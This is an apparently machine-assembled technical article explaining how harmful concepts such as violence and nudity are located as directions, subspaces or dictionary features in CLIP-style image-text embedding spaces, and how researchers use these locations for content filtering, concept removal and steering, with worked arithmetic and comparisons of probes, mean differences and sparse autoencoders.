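# Locating harmful concepts in joint image-text embedding spaces, and using their location for defence

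## What a joint embedding space is and what it means for a concept to have a place in it

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from an input such as a photograph or a sentence. In a joint embedding space, separate networks (encoders) place images and texts so that matching items lie close together. A photograph of a dog on a beach, for example, lands near the words "a dog on a beach" and far from "a tax form". The best-known model of this kind is OpenAI's CLIP, published in 2021. Many image search tools, image generators and chatbots that accept pictures build on its vectors or those of its successors. CLIP learned from pictures and captions on the open web, so its space represents violence, nudity and hatred as well as dogs and beaches. Researchers try to locate harmful concepts so that they can flag harmful inputs, retrain the encoder, remove a concept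 from an image generator or make a chatbot refuse. Attackers can study the same locations. Whether the locations also help defenders depends on how definite they are, and "location" can mean several different things.

### How CLIP builds the space

Closeness in CLIP's space is a matter of angle. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

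Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show how a search works. Suppose the text encoder turns a query into (3, 4), and the image encoder has turned one stored photograph into (4, 3) and another into (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. The first photograph scores (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 against the query and the second scores (12 − 12)/25 = 0, so the search returns the first. CLIP classifies an image in the same way, by comparing it with captions such as "an image of a lion" and "an image of a tiger" and choosing the caption with the highest score.

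To train the encoders, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, looking for texts that contained one of 500,000 search terms. They first tried training a network to predict each image's caption word for word, but this was slow. They switched to predicting only which caption belonged to which image, which was far more efficient. This method, called contrastive training, pulls the embeddings of matching images and captions together and pushes those of mismatched ones apart. Of the N² possible pairings in a batch of N pairs, N are correct and N² − N are wrong. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each training step compared the correct pairings with more than a billion wrong ones.

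The loss, the quantity that training drives down, goes by the name InfoNCE. Write $v_i$ for the vector of image i and $t_i$ for the vector of its caption. In the two-way form that Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, give, here averaged over the batch, it is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(v_i,t_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(v_j,t_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

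In the first fraction, the numerator grows with the similarity between image i and its own caption. The denominator adds up the same quantity over all N captions in the batch, including the correct one. The fraction therefore lies between 0 and 1 and behaves like the probability of picking the correct caption for image i. Its negative logarithm is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1 and large when it is small, so a good match adds little to the loss and a bad one adds a lot. The second fraction swaps the roles and compares caption i with every image. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in similarity matters. At 0.07, where CLIP's training started, an increase of 0.1 in cosine similarity multiplies a pairing's weight by about four. At 0.01, the lowest value that Radford and colleagues allowed, it multiplies the weight by about 22,000.

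This formula requires an image to be more similar to its correct caption than to the other captions, but that similarity need not be close to 1. In practice, image vectors and text vectors occupy separate parts of the space, which is known as the modality gap. The formula also contains nothing about harm. If violent images sit together, they do so because people on the web wrote similar words next to them.

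### Concepts as directions

Comparing an image with a caption means taking a weighted sum of the entries in the image vector, using the caption vector's entries as weights. A caption is therefore a linear classifier of images, as *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) points out. This makes it natural to expect that concepts in general correspond to directions. This idea, the linear representation hypothesis, is older than CLIP. The standard example, which *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats, comes from word vectors, where subtracting "women" from "men" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "queen" from "king".

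It is still a hypothesis, and it comes in several strengths. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, separate three versions that people often run together. Under linear separability, some linear classifier can tell whether the concept is present. Under directional linearity, every pair of inputs that differ only in the concept differs along one fixed vector, though perhaps by varying amounts:

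$$\phi(z')-\phi(z)=\alpha\,v$$

Here φ gives the embedding, v is the concept direction and α may change from pair to pair. Additive linearity also fixes α, so a concept contributes the same vector wherever it appears. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Spaces of Meanings* that sums of a small set of "ideal word" vectors approximate CLIP's embeddings, which is evidence for something close to the additive version. Separability is a much weaker property, because a classifier can tell violent pictures from peaceful ones even when no single vector leads from the peaceful version of each scene to the violent one.

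Sonthalia and colleagues tested the directional version on 46 vision encoders and ten families of concepts. For the step from "two" to "three", they matched each handwritten 2 with a similar handwritten 3, subtracted one embedding from the other, and checked whether each difference lined up with the average of the others. They also tested whether the direction from handwritten digits fitted raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. Directions beat a random baseline in 99.1% of tests within one type of image and 52.2% of tests across types. CLIP did much better than an encoder trained on fixed labels. For two-to-three, CLIP passed all twelve cross-type tests, while the other encoder passed four. But passing only means beating chance, and CLIP's average cosines for this step ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 within a type and from 0.08 to 0.29 across types. A direction whose cosine with the true change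 is 0.08 is not much use for editing.

Transfer also depends on the concept. Dog-to-horse transferred across types in 99.3% of tests, but dry-to-wet did so in 18.3%. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that transfer is easy where the visual cue stays the same, as the shape of a horse does in photographs and sketches. None of their ten families was a kind of harm, but "violence" probably transfers less easily than "horse", because a fistfight, a bombed street and a threatening note look so different.

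The directions may also depend on the method used to find them, not just on the model. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP and three other models. These networks rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, which can hold more concepts than the space has dimensions if the directions are nearly at right angles and only a few are active at once. When they repeated the training on one of the models, SigLIP2, with five random seeds, the 4,096 learned directions had an average similarity of only 0.16 between runs, but the 512 most used, which carried about 99% of the activity, averaged 0.92. Directions for common concepts are therefore stable, but those for rare concepts may not be, including the many specific harms that are rare in ordinary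 image collections.

When one direction is too little, researchers use a subspace, the set of all combinations of a few directions. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, build one by embedding a list of terms for a harm category and keeping the k directions that account for most of those vectors. If the columns of a matrix U hold these directions, at right angles and of length 1, the share of a vector x that lies inside the subspace is

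$$\frac{\|U^{\top}x\|^2}{\|x\|^2}$$

For x = (1, 2, 2), the subspace of the first two coordinates accounts for 5/9 of the vector's squared length. Deleting that subspace leaves (0, 0, 2) and also removes any harmless information those two coordinates carried.

A region is a set of points that can have any shape and may be in several disconnected pieces. A direction with a cut-off defines a simple region containing every point beyond a flat boundary. A set of known harmful examples with a radius around each defines a more irregular region. Knowing that a vector lies in such a region is enough to block the input, but not enough by itself to determine which way to move the vector to make it safe.

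### Three places to look

Researchers look for this structure in three kinds of vector. One is the single output vector that CLIP gives each image and each text in a shared space. Contrastive training has shaped both the image and the text vectors, and search and zero-shot classification use them directly.

Image generators use a separate vector for each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt. The original Stable Diffusion gets these vectors from a frozen CLIP text encoder, as *Training-Free Location-Aware Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) describes. Cross-attention layers then compare each part of the unfinished picture with each token vector and mix in the content of the tokens that fit best. CLIP's training loss directly compared images with only one text vector, the one at the end-of-text marker, after a further linear map. A direction in the joint space is therefore not guaranteed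 to have a counterpart among the token vectors the generator uses.

Newer generators rely less on CLIP. According to *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026), FLUX.1 combined CLIP with T5, a text-only language model, and FLUX.2 uses a Mistral language model with about 24 billion parameters. In a comparison in *i1* (2026), T5-family encoders outperformed CLIP-style ones, though adding a CLIP variant alongside them still helped. FLUX.2's text vectors do not come from image-text matching, so results about Stable Diffusion's text encoder need to be rechecked on FLUX.2.

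The remaining place is inside multimodal language models, which take images as well as text and answer in words. LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), takes image features from CLIP and uses a small learned map to convert them into the space of the language model's word embeddings, so the model can process them like words. The vectors the model computes at each layer are its hidden states. As *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains, training adjusts the map to help the language model reproduce captions. This stage uses no contrastive loss, so training doesn't directly move an image's hidden states closer to those of a sentence with the same meaning.

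In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) show that it can matter whether a concept's direction is computed from images or from words. In LLaVA-Next, a later version of LLaVA, they took the average hidden state for images of one class, subtracted the average for another, and added the result to the model's image tokens. This changed the model's descriptions as intended. When they steered towards "pizza", for example, the model described hay bales on a farm as a picnic. A vector computed the same way from the words for the two classes steered no better than a random one, although words can classify images reasonably well in CLIP's output space. The layer also matters, since blanking out all image tokens after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the answers. The model's design matters too. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) finds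 that image and text states gradually merge when images enter as tokens at the start, but stay apart when image features enter separately at each layer.

### What counts as harmful

A dataset's categories and labellers determine what counts as "harmful", because none of these spaces comes with a label for harm. Three related lists of harm categories are the most widely used in the field.

| Dataset | Categories |
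|---|---|
| I2P (7) | hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images, illegal activity |
| ViSU (20) | violence, brutality, cruelty, abuse, harm, suffering, humiliation, suicide; hate, harassment; sexual content, nudity, obscene gestures; blood, bodily fluids; weapons; theft, vandalism, drug use, illegal activity in general |
| ViSUv2 (28) | the 20 of ViSU, plus discrimination, extremist ideologies, slurs, body shaming, mental health issues, shocking, vulgar humor, substance abuse |

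*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that real users wrote for Stable Diffusion and that tend to produce inappropriate images, meaning images that "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". Schramowski and colleagues say that what counts as inappropriate is highly subjective and varies between cultures. An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so it is often impossible to tell from a prompt's wording that the image will be inappropriate.

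The same paper lists 20 terms modelled on the content policies of commercial image generators. *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) uses the list almost word for word for ViSU, a collection of 165,000 safe image-caption pairs with unsafe counterparts. For ViSUv2, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, looked for harmful concepts that the 20 terms had missed. They embedded the category names and 578 finer harmful concepts with CLIP, grouped the concepts into 30 clusters, picked the eight clusters farthest from the category names, and asked ChatGPT to help name them.

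These benchmarks are somewhat circular, because they are partly built from the CLIP geometry they are used to measure. The eight new categories were chosen using CLIP distances, and I2P's prompts came from a website that ranks search results by CLIP similarity. Individual categories are also debatable. "Blood" and "weapons" include surgery and museum displays, and many people would object to listing "mental health issues" with "cruelty". The labels come mostly from software. When people checked 1,000 of ViSUv2's generated pairs, they agreed with 86% of the text labels and 81% of the image labels.

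### How harmful material gets in, and where it goes

Harmful material enters through the training data. Hundreds of millions of web images are too many to inspect by hand, and some collectors chose not to filter them. LAION-5B, a public set of image-text pairs, marks potentially inappropriate items but keeps them for research. The first Stable Diffusion was trained on 2.3 billion English pairs from it, with the marked items included.

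Schramowski and colleagues retrieved the 100 LAION images closest in CLIP space to a neutral phrase about Japanese bodies, and 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across 50 countries. Given the same phrase, Stable Diffusion produced nudes more than 75% of the time, compared with 35% across all the countries. The bias was smaller but still present in version 2.0, which was trained on data with sexual content filtered out but used a text encoder trained without that filtering. The remaining bias may come from the encoder, but the filtered data may also have kept some of it.

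*Safe-CLIP*, by Poppi and colleagues, describes three kinds of system that use the space. In search, an unsafe query lands near unsafe images and retrieves them. In image generation, an unsafe prompt leads to an unsafe picture. In visual chat, an offensive image can draw an offensive description. A repair to the encoder could in principle help all three. Unsafe material could instead be removed from the training data, though Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all of it. Their safeguard steers pictures away from inappropriate content by using what the generator has already learned about such content, so it would not work if the generator had learned nothing about it.

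## How a harmful direction is found

A safeguard that relies on what a model has already learned about harm needs a vector for the harmful concept. The data required to find one ranges from a single phrase to more than a million images. Different methods also produce vectors suited to different uses. A vector that reliably detects violence may have almost no effect, or an unintended one, when a researcher adds it to a model's activations.

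### Comparing with a description

The cheapest method needs only words. A researcher writes a description of the harm, such as "a photo of a violent scene", embeds it as a vector t, and scores each new image or prompt x by

$$s(x)=\cos(x,t)$$

Items above a chosen cut-off count as harmful, and the text vector itself serves as the direction.

The usual error is a bad cut-off. CLIP's training only requires the right caption to beat the wrong ones, so a similarity of 0.25 means little by itself. A surgical photograph may well score higher than a picture of a threat, because the description and the photograph both involve blood. Adding a harmless description helps. If all vectors have length 1, an item is closer to the harmful description than to the harmless one when

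$$x\cdot(t_{\text{harm}}-t_{\text{safe}})>0$$

Two captions are therefore enough to define a direction, and only relative similarity matters. The result still depends heavily on how the captions are worded. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) addresses this by comparing each prompt with sets of benign and harmful concepts. It first uses a small added network to adjust CLIP's text vectors for this comparison.

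### Subtracting averages

With a handful of examples on each side, a researcher can replace the single captions with averages. Write μ for the average vector of each group. The difference of means, scaled to length 1, is

$$v=\frac{\mu_{\text{unsafe}}-\mu_{\text{safe}}}{\|\mu_{\text{unsafe}}-\mu_{\text{safe}}\|}$$

The score of a new item is v · x, and a natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two averages.

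Suppose the safe examples average (0.8, 0.6) and the unsafe ones (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the safe average from the unsafe one removes what the groups have in common and leaves the difference between them, (−0.2, 0.2). Dividing this by its length gives the direction (−0.707, 0.707). The midpoint between the averages, (0.7, 0.7), scores 0 along this direction, so the threshold is 0. A new item at (0.5, 0.866) scores −0.354 + 0.612, or about 0.26, and counts as unsafe. Its cosine similarity is 0.99 with the unsafe average and 0.92 with the safe one, so by that measure it looks like a close match for both.

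Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, turned such a direction into a training reward for Stable Diffusion v1.4. Their method is reinforcement learning: the generator makes 16 images for a prompt, a reward scores each one, and training makes the better-scoring images more likely. An ordinary reward for matching the prompt would encourage unsafe images whenever the prompt is unsafe. To avoid this, they embedded five safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and three explicit ones, using a CLIP-style model tuned to human preferences. Their direction runs from unsafe to safe, the opposite sign to the example above. If a prompt's vector t has a negative score on it, the reward compares the image with a shifted vector instead:

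$$t'=\frac{t+\alpha v_{\text{safe}}}{\|t+\alpha v_{\text{safe}}\|},\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

In the two-dimensional example, a prompt at (0.5, 0.866) moves to about (0.86, 0.51). The score of an image that matches the original prompt perfectly falls from 1.00 to 0.87, while the score of an image at the safe average rises from 0.92 to 0.99. Safer images now score higher, although the generator still receives the original prompt.

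The share of pictures generated from I2P prompts that an automatic classifier rated inappropriate fell from 48.9% to 18.07%, and a nudity detector's count of exposed body parts fell from 646 to 31. The rate for violence also fell, from 46.3% to 17.3%, even though the unsafe training prompts were all about nudity. A version without safe phrases reduced the body-part count to 15, but the classifier still rated 33.43% of its pictures inappropriate. The abstract reports 18.07% and 15 together, although no single version achieved both.

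The safe side of the subtraction matters because moving away from one point in a space with hundreds of dimensions can lead almost anywhere. When Kumar and colleagues penalised only similarity to unsafe text, the generator drifted towards structureless images. FID, a measure of distance from real photographs, rose from 91 to 167, whereas with the steered reward it rose only to 99.

A difference of means picks up anything that differs between the groups on average, even if the difference has nothing to do with harm. The safe phrases are general verdicts ("appropriate image") and the unsafe ones describe bodies, so the direction may partly separate verdicts from descriptions. The choice of phrases matters. With a larger set written by ChatGPT, the score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures show the requested objects, colours and positions, fell to 10.8%, from 42.08% for the original generator.

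A threshold of 0 can also flag safe prompts. The midpoint between the explicit and safe averages scores 0 only if both averages have the same length, and the more a group of unit vectors varies, the shorter its average is. If the three explicit phrases are more alike than the five safe ones, the midpoint scores above 0, and the threshold flags some prompts that are closer to the safe average.

### Training a classifier

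A linear probe needs more labelled examples, typically dozens to thousands. In its logistic form it estimates the probability that x is unsafe as

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Training chooses the weights w and the offset b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. A support vector machine uses the same kind of boundary but minimises

$$\sum_i\max\bigl(0,\;1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\bigr)+\lambda\|w\|^2$$

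where y is +1 for unsafe examples and −1 for safe ones. Examples well on the correct side add nothing to the sum, so the borderline ones determine the boundary. Either way, the output is a cut-off and a vector w at right angles to the boundary. According to *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), this weight vector is the most common source of concept directions.

A probe's weights w can point in a different direction from the concept, and treating the two directions as the same is a common mistake. Suppose one entry of a vector records blood plus red light, and another records red light alone. The best way to detect blood is to subtract the second entry from the first, so a good probe has weights (1, −1). But adding blood to a scene changes only the first entry, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). Moving a vector along (1, −1) would add blood but also remove red light, which isn't part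 of the concept.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in image classifiers. They planted artificial concepts in the training images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness in X-rays of hands. They had each image with and without the concept, so they knew the true change in the activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, support vector machines separated the two groups better than the difference of means did, but the difference of means was closer to the true change. A probe's high accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its weights are the right vector for editing.

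A probe also depends on its harmless examples. If these are all landscapes and furniture, the boundary may fall anywhere between them and violence, so the probe could classify boxing or surgery as either harmful or harmless. Park and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on unsafe terms and unrelated harmless terms, then also tested it on harmless terms close in meaning to the unsafe ones.

### Averaging over matched pairs

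Matched pairs take more work to collect, because each unsafe example needs a safe counterpart that differs only in the harm. For n pairs with unsafe vectors $x_i^{+}$ and safe vectors $x_i^{-}$, the direction is

$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i^{+}-x_i^{-}\right)$$

Pairing changes which examples are used but not the arithmetic, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. If every picture of a fight on a street has a counterpart showing a handshake on the same street, the streets cancel out.

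With pairs, a researcher can also check whether each pair's difference points in a similar direction to the average of the other differences, as Sonthalia and colleagues did. If the cosines between them are near 0, the average mixes changes that have little in common.

The typical error is to use pairs that differ in more than harmfulness. Adding pairs reduces the effect of accidental differences, but not of systematic ones. If the unsafe captions are always longer and cruder than the safe ones, length and crudeness become part of the direction. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) describes the fixed pairings of earlier work as noisy and instead moves each unsafe input towards a nearby safe alternative.

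Photographs rarely come in pairs, so Sonthalia and colleagues built approximate pairs by matching images one-to-one to minimise the total distance between their embeddings. The matching affects the consistency check but not the average direction, since every image enters the average exactly once whichever partner it gets. It also relies on distances in the space under study to determine which images are alike.

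Directions transfer poorly between kinds of image, which means that a model can learn one concept several times. Sonthalia and colleagues call this fragmented linearity. In CLIP, the direction from clean to dirty computed from pictures of rooms had an average cosine of 0.62 with the changes in individual rooms. A direction computed from carpets reached only 0.17 on rooms. Across the 46 encoders, those with more consistent directions within one kind of scene tended to have directions that transferred better.

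When a harmful concept is split across several directions, their average matches none of them well. If k directions are all at right angles to each other, their average has a cosine of 1/√k with each, which is 0.5 for four directions and 0.33 for nine. A single "violence" vector could be such an average. This is one reason to compute directions separately for each harm category, as DTVI and CALM do for image generators.

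### Learning a dictionary

All the methods so far can find only a harm that someone thought to describe or label. A sparse autoencoder starts from unlabelled vectors, often more than a million of them, and leaves the naming for later. The individual entries of CLIP's vectors are little use as a starting point because, as Crabbé and colleagues found, they superpose many concepts. In the form that Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) give in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, the network computes

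$$z=\sigma\bigl(E(x-b)\bigr),\qquad \hat{x}=Dz+b$$

and training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The encoder E and the function σ turn x into a long list z of feature strengths, most of them zero. The decoder D rebuilds x by adding up one direction per active feature, each multiplied by its strength. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises using too many features. Training produces a dictionary of thousands of directions. A researcher still needs labels to pick out the harmful ones, and can do this by comparing each feature's average strength on harmful and harmless examples.

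In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested how many of these directions control anything. Their dictionary for one late layer of CLIP's image encoder had 49,152 features. They set one feature at a time to a very high value across the whole image and recorded how the probabilities that CLIP gave to 5,000 words changed. Their score is the sum of the squared changes, which is about 1 if all the probability moves to one word and about 1/n if it spreads evenly over n words.

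Of 12,000 sampled features, 1,322 scored above 0.1 and so counted as steerable, including about 100 that moved nearly all the probability to a single word. A "dragon" feature did this, while an "apache" feature spread the probability over words like "aircraft" and "rescue". The score doesn't depend on whether the words are related, so a feature that promotes both "carrot" and "organization" can still count as steerable. The features nevertheless gave far more control than CLIP's own neurons, reaching about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for the neurons, when a quarter of each was sampled.

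Switching features off can also be useful. A misleading word written across a photograph can make CLIP misclassify it. Joseph and colleagues found 495 features associated with such writing and set them to zero, which raised accuracy on three test sets by 4 to 25 percentage points and lowered it on ordinary photographs by 0.7 points. The same approach helped much less when the landscape behind a bird was misleading, where accuracy on the hardest group rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%. Violence is often spread over a whole scene, so it may be more like the landscape case.

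A large dictionary may lack the concept one needs, and its labels may be wrong. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 65,536 features on a larger CLIP encoder, using ImageNet photos. They named each feature automatically, then forced it to a high value while LLaVA described a blank white image in one word. Only 18.84% of the features scored above average both for having a clear meaning and for making LLaVA name it. Another 25.03% changed the answer without having a clear meaning, and 19.87% had a clear meaning but little effect. Between 27% and 45% of the concepts on two ImageNet-related lists had no feature at all. Harmful concepts are probably covered less well, since ImageNet contains few examples of most of them. One solution is to choose the concepts first. Kulkarni and colleagues removed weak features and trained new ones for a specified list of concepts, and DACO, a system for multimodal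 language models, uses a dictionary of 15,000 concepts.

Adding a dictionary after CLIP is trained can also make it less accurate. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) report in *SPARSE CLIP* that replacing CLIP's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction lowered classification accuracy by one to two percentage points. They instead trained CLIP from scratch with 55,296 non-negative output features, of which fewer than 1% are active for a typical image. Average classification accuracy rose by 0.5 points, but retrieval got worse. This method requires retraining CLIP, so it doesn't help the many systems that already use the original.

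*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) needs no example images. It splits CLIP's weight matrices into singular vectors, which are directions that a matrix stretches by fixed factors. A language model then rates how strongly each vector relates to the seven I2P harms. Strongly related directions get a factor of 0, and moderately related ones get −1, which reverses their effect. Without example images, the method relies entirely on the language model's interpretation of each vector.

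### From reading to control

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, show how far apart reading and control can be. They looked for the directions of six colours in three multimodal language models, using computer-drawn shapes, and then tried to make the models see the wrong colour in 60 real photographs. To change colour A to colour B, they edited each image vector h as follows:

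$$h'=h-(h\cdot v_A)\,v_A+(h\cdot v_A)\,v_B$$

This removes the part of h that lies along A and adds the same amount along B. A trial succeeded if the model then reported colour B.

| Source of the direction | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a linear probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Probe weights restricted to a shared subspace | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Average for the colour minus overall average | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

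Each average in the bottom row is the typical position of a colour's vectors relative to all the others, not a boundary between colours. Savietto and colleagues think the plain probes learned shortcuts, which are directions that separate the training examples but aren't used by the model. Restricting the probe weights to the main directions they share discards some of these shortcuts. This made the probes work in InternVL2.5 but not in Gemma 3.

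The comparison is imperfect because the probes were trained on scenes with several shapes, while the averages came from images with a single shape. The size of the edit also depends on h · v_A, so a probe direction produces only a small edit if the vectors have only a small component along it. Colours are an easy case, since no drawing isolates "harassment" as simply as a drawing of a plain red square isolates "red".

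Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made a tighter comparison, though only with text inputs. They used a family of directions

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

where Σ describes how much, and in which directions, the vectors vary within each group. A small λ gives a probe that corrects for this variation, like the probe that subtracts red light. A very large λ gives the plain difference of means. To keep the comparison fair, they set every push to change the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked best closer to the difference of means than reading did, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The plain difference wasn't always the best choice, however. For sentiment, a direction partway along the family steered 27–56% more strongly, although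 this gain shrank or disappeared when the texts for finding and testing the direction matched.

In vision models too, class averages do not always work better than probes for steering. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-VL using the same edit size for every method. With 256 labelled images per concept, probes changed the reported colour in 57.0% of trials and class averages in 39.8%. This suggests that the probes in Savietto and colleagues' experiment failed partly because of the edit size or the training images. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) likewise reports that probe weights could change small models' descriptions as intended while keeping the rest accurate.

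de Senneville and colleagues did better than both by starting from the model's answer. They asked the model a question, such as which word best describes an object's colour, and calculated how small changes to the image vectors would affect its reply. If J holds these rates of change, averaged over a few images, and each w is the model's output vector for a word, the steering direction is

$$\delta=J^{\top}(w_{\text{target}}-w_{\text{source}})$$

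With only 16 images per concept, this method changed the colour in 83.5% of trials. In a test on 570 attributes, with every method tuned to succeed 40% of the time, it unintentionally changed the model's name for the object in 4.7% of cases, compared with 16.8% for probes and 19.7% for averages. But it was less accurate than a probe at reading object names (78.7% against 86.8%). For rare attributes, it also needed images that showed the attribute, which could be a problem for rare harms. The directions also made it easier to alter an image's pixels so that a model misreads it, and de Senneville and colleagues withheld the code for those experiments.

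## Whether harmful content forms one region

A single direction for "harm" is useful only if different harms lie in roughly the same part of the embedding space. *SpaceVLM* (2025) reports that CLIP's embeddings of one visual concept, such as "dog", occupy a compact region, and that a single cosine cut-off can determine whether a new embedding belongs to it. Many safeguards for image generators treat harm as the same kind of concept, computing one unsafe direction or subspace from a list of harmful words and applying it to every prompt. But dogs look alike, whereas a slur, a drug deal and an open wound have little in common except that content policies forbid them.

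### How much the categories overlap

Park and colleagues tested the assumption in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4, which can represent a phrase as a vector of 768 numbers. For each of the seven I2P categories, they had ChatGPT write 30 harmful words or short phrases, such as "stalking" for harassment and "forgery" for illegal activity. As controls, they used unrelated harmless categories of similar size, and groups of dog breeds, which are related to each other. They subtracted each category's average vector before building its k-dimensional subspace.

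To compare two such subspaces, they used principal angles. Two lines have one angle between them, and two k-dimensional subspaces have k. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The next is the smallest angle among directions at right angles to that pair, and so on. Two planes in a room, for example, share a line, so their first principal angle is 0 and their second is the ordinary angle between the planes. If the columns of U and V hold the two sets of directions, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of $U^{\top}V$. Averaging their squares gives an overlap score:

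$$\mathrm{ov}(U,V)=\frac{1}{k}\|U^{\top}V\|_F^2=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i$$

The score is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. Random subspaces average k/768.

| Pair of subspaces (k from 4 to 12) | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Two groups of dog breeds | 0.076 |
| Two unsafe categories | 0.028 |
| Two unrelated harmless categories | 0.021 |
| Two random subspaces | 0.005–0.016 |

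By this measure, two kinds of harm overlap only slightly more than two unrelated harmless topics. Even the dog breeds score low, because subspaces with few dimensions are nearly at right angles in a 768-dimensional space, so the order of the scores is more informative than their size. The dog breeds' overlap of 0.076 corresponds to a typical angle of about 74°, compared with 80° for the unsafe categories and 82° for the harmless ones.

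A category's subspace also depends on which words are on the list. When Park and colleagues built two subspaces from different samples of the same unsafe category, the overlap was 0.34 with 5 terms per sample, 0.56 with 10 and 0.65 with 20. For harmless categories, the overlap was slightly higher, at 0.37, 0.62 and 0.73. The figures for 20 terms are probably too high for both groups, because two samples of 20 from a list of 30 must share some terms.

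Park and colleagues fitted a subspace to six pooled categories and measured the share of the seventh's squared length that it captured. This share stayed far below the share for the six, and adding more directions did not close the gap. Some gap was inevitable because the subspace was fitted to the same terms that represented the six. New terms from those categories would have made a fairer comparison.

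The groups are also loose partly because of how the categories are defined. The categories come from an earlier benchmark, and "illegal activity" includes poaching, tax evasion and kidnapping, while kidnapping is also listed under violence. Dividing harm differently might produce tighter groups, though probably not a single one.

### Why a wider subspace does more damage

If a few directions capture too little, the obvious remedy is to use more. How many more depends on how widely the harmful terms spread, which Park and colleagues measured with the effective rank. If $p_j$ is the share of the variation that lies along direction j, then

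$$\mathrm{erank}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Bigr)$$

Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6, because one direction has most of the total. The seven unsafe categories had effective ranks of around 22 each, and all seven together had an effective rank of 187.

After subtracting the average, 30 terms can span at most 29 dimensions and 210 terms at most 209, so the effective ranks of 22 and 187 are both close to the maximum for lists of these lengths. The two figures are also not quite consistent. Seven sets with an effective rank of 22 and no shared directions would reach only 154 when pooled, or 160 with the differences between their averages, so the figures may have been computed differently. It is safe to conclude that these 210 terms don't concentrate in a few directions, but not that harm has 187 dimensions.

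Each additional direction deleted also removes something from harmless vectors. Suppose three coordinates record attack, blood and hospital, with "stabbing" at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "surgery" at (0, 0.6, 0.8). Deleting the attack coordinate removes 64% of the squared length of "stabbing" and leaves "surgery" unchanged. Deleting blood as well removes the rest of "stabbing", but also 36% of "surgery", which then points in the same direction as "hospital". Park and colleagues describe this trade-off as one between coverage, which is how much of the harmful content the subspace captures, and selectivity, which is how little deleting it disturbs everything else. Deleting a subspace with 187 of the 768 dimensions would remove about 24% of the squared length of even a random vector.

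Harmless terms that are close in meaning to harmful ones are the most likely to be wrongly flagged. Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier that caught 94.5% of the unsafe terms held back from training and wrongly flagged 3.4% of general harmless terms such as "waterfall" and "notebook". But it flagged 27.0% of safety-adjacent terms, which came from combat sports, historical conflict, action films, medical emergencies, and hunting and butchery. Some of these errors are unavoidable because a word gets the same vector whichever meaning is intended, and only the rest of the prompt can show which one applies. For example, "bleeding" is on both the self-harm and medical lists, and "skinning" is on both the shocking and butchery lists.

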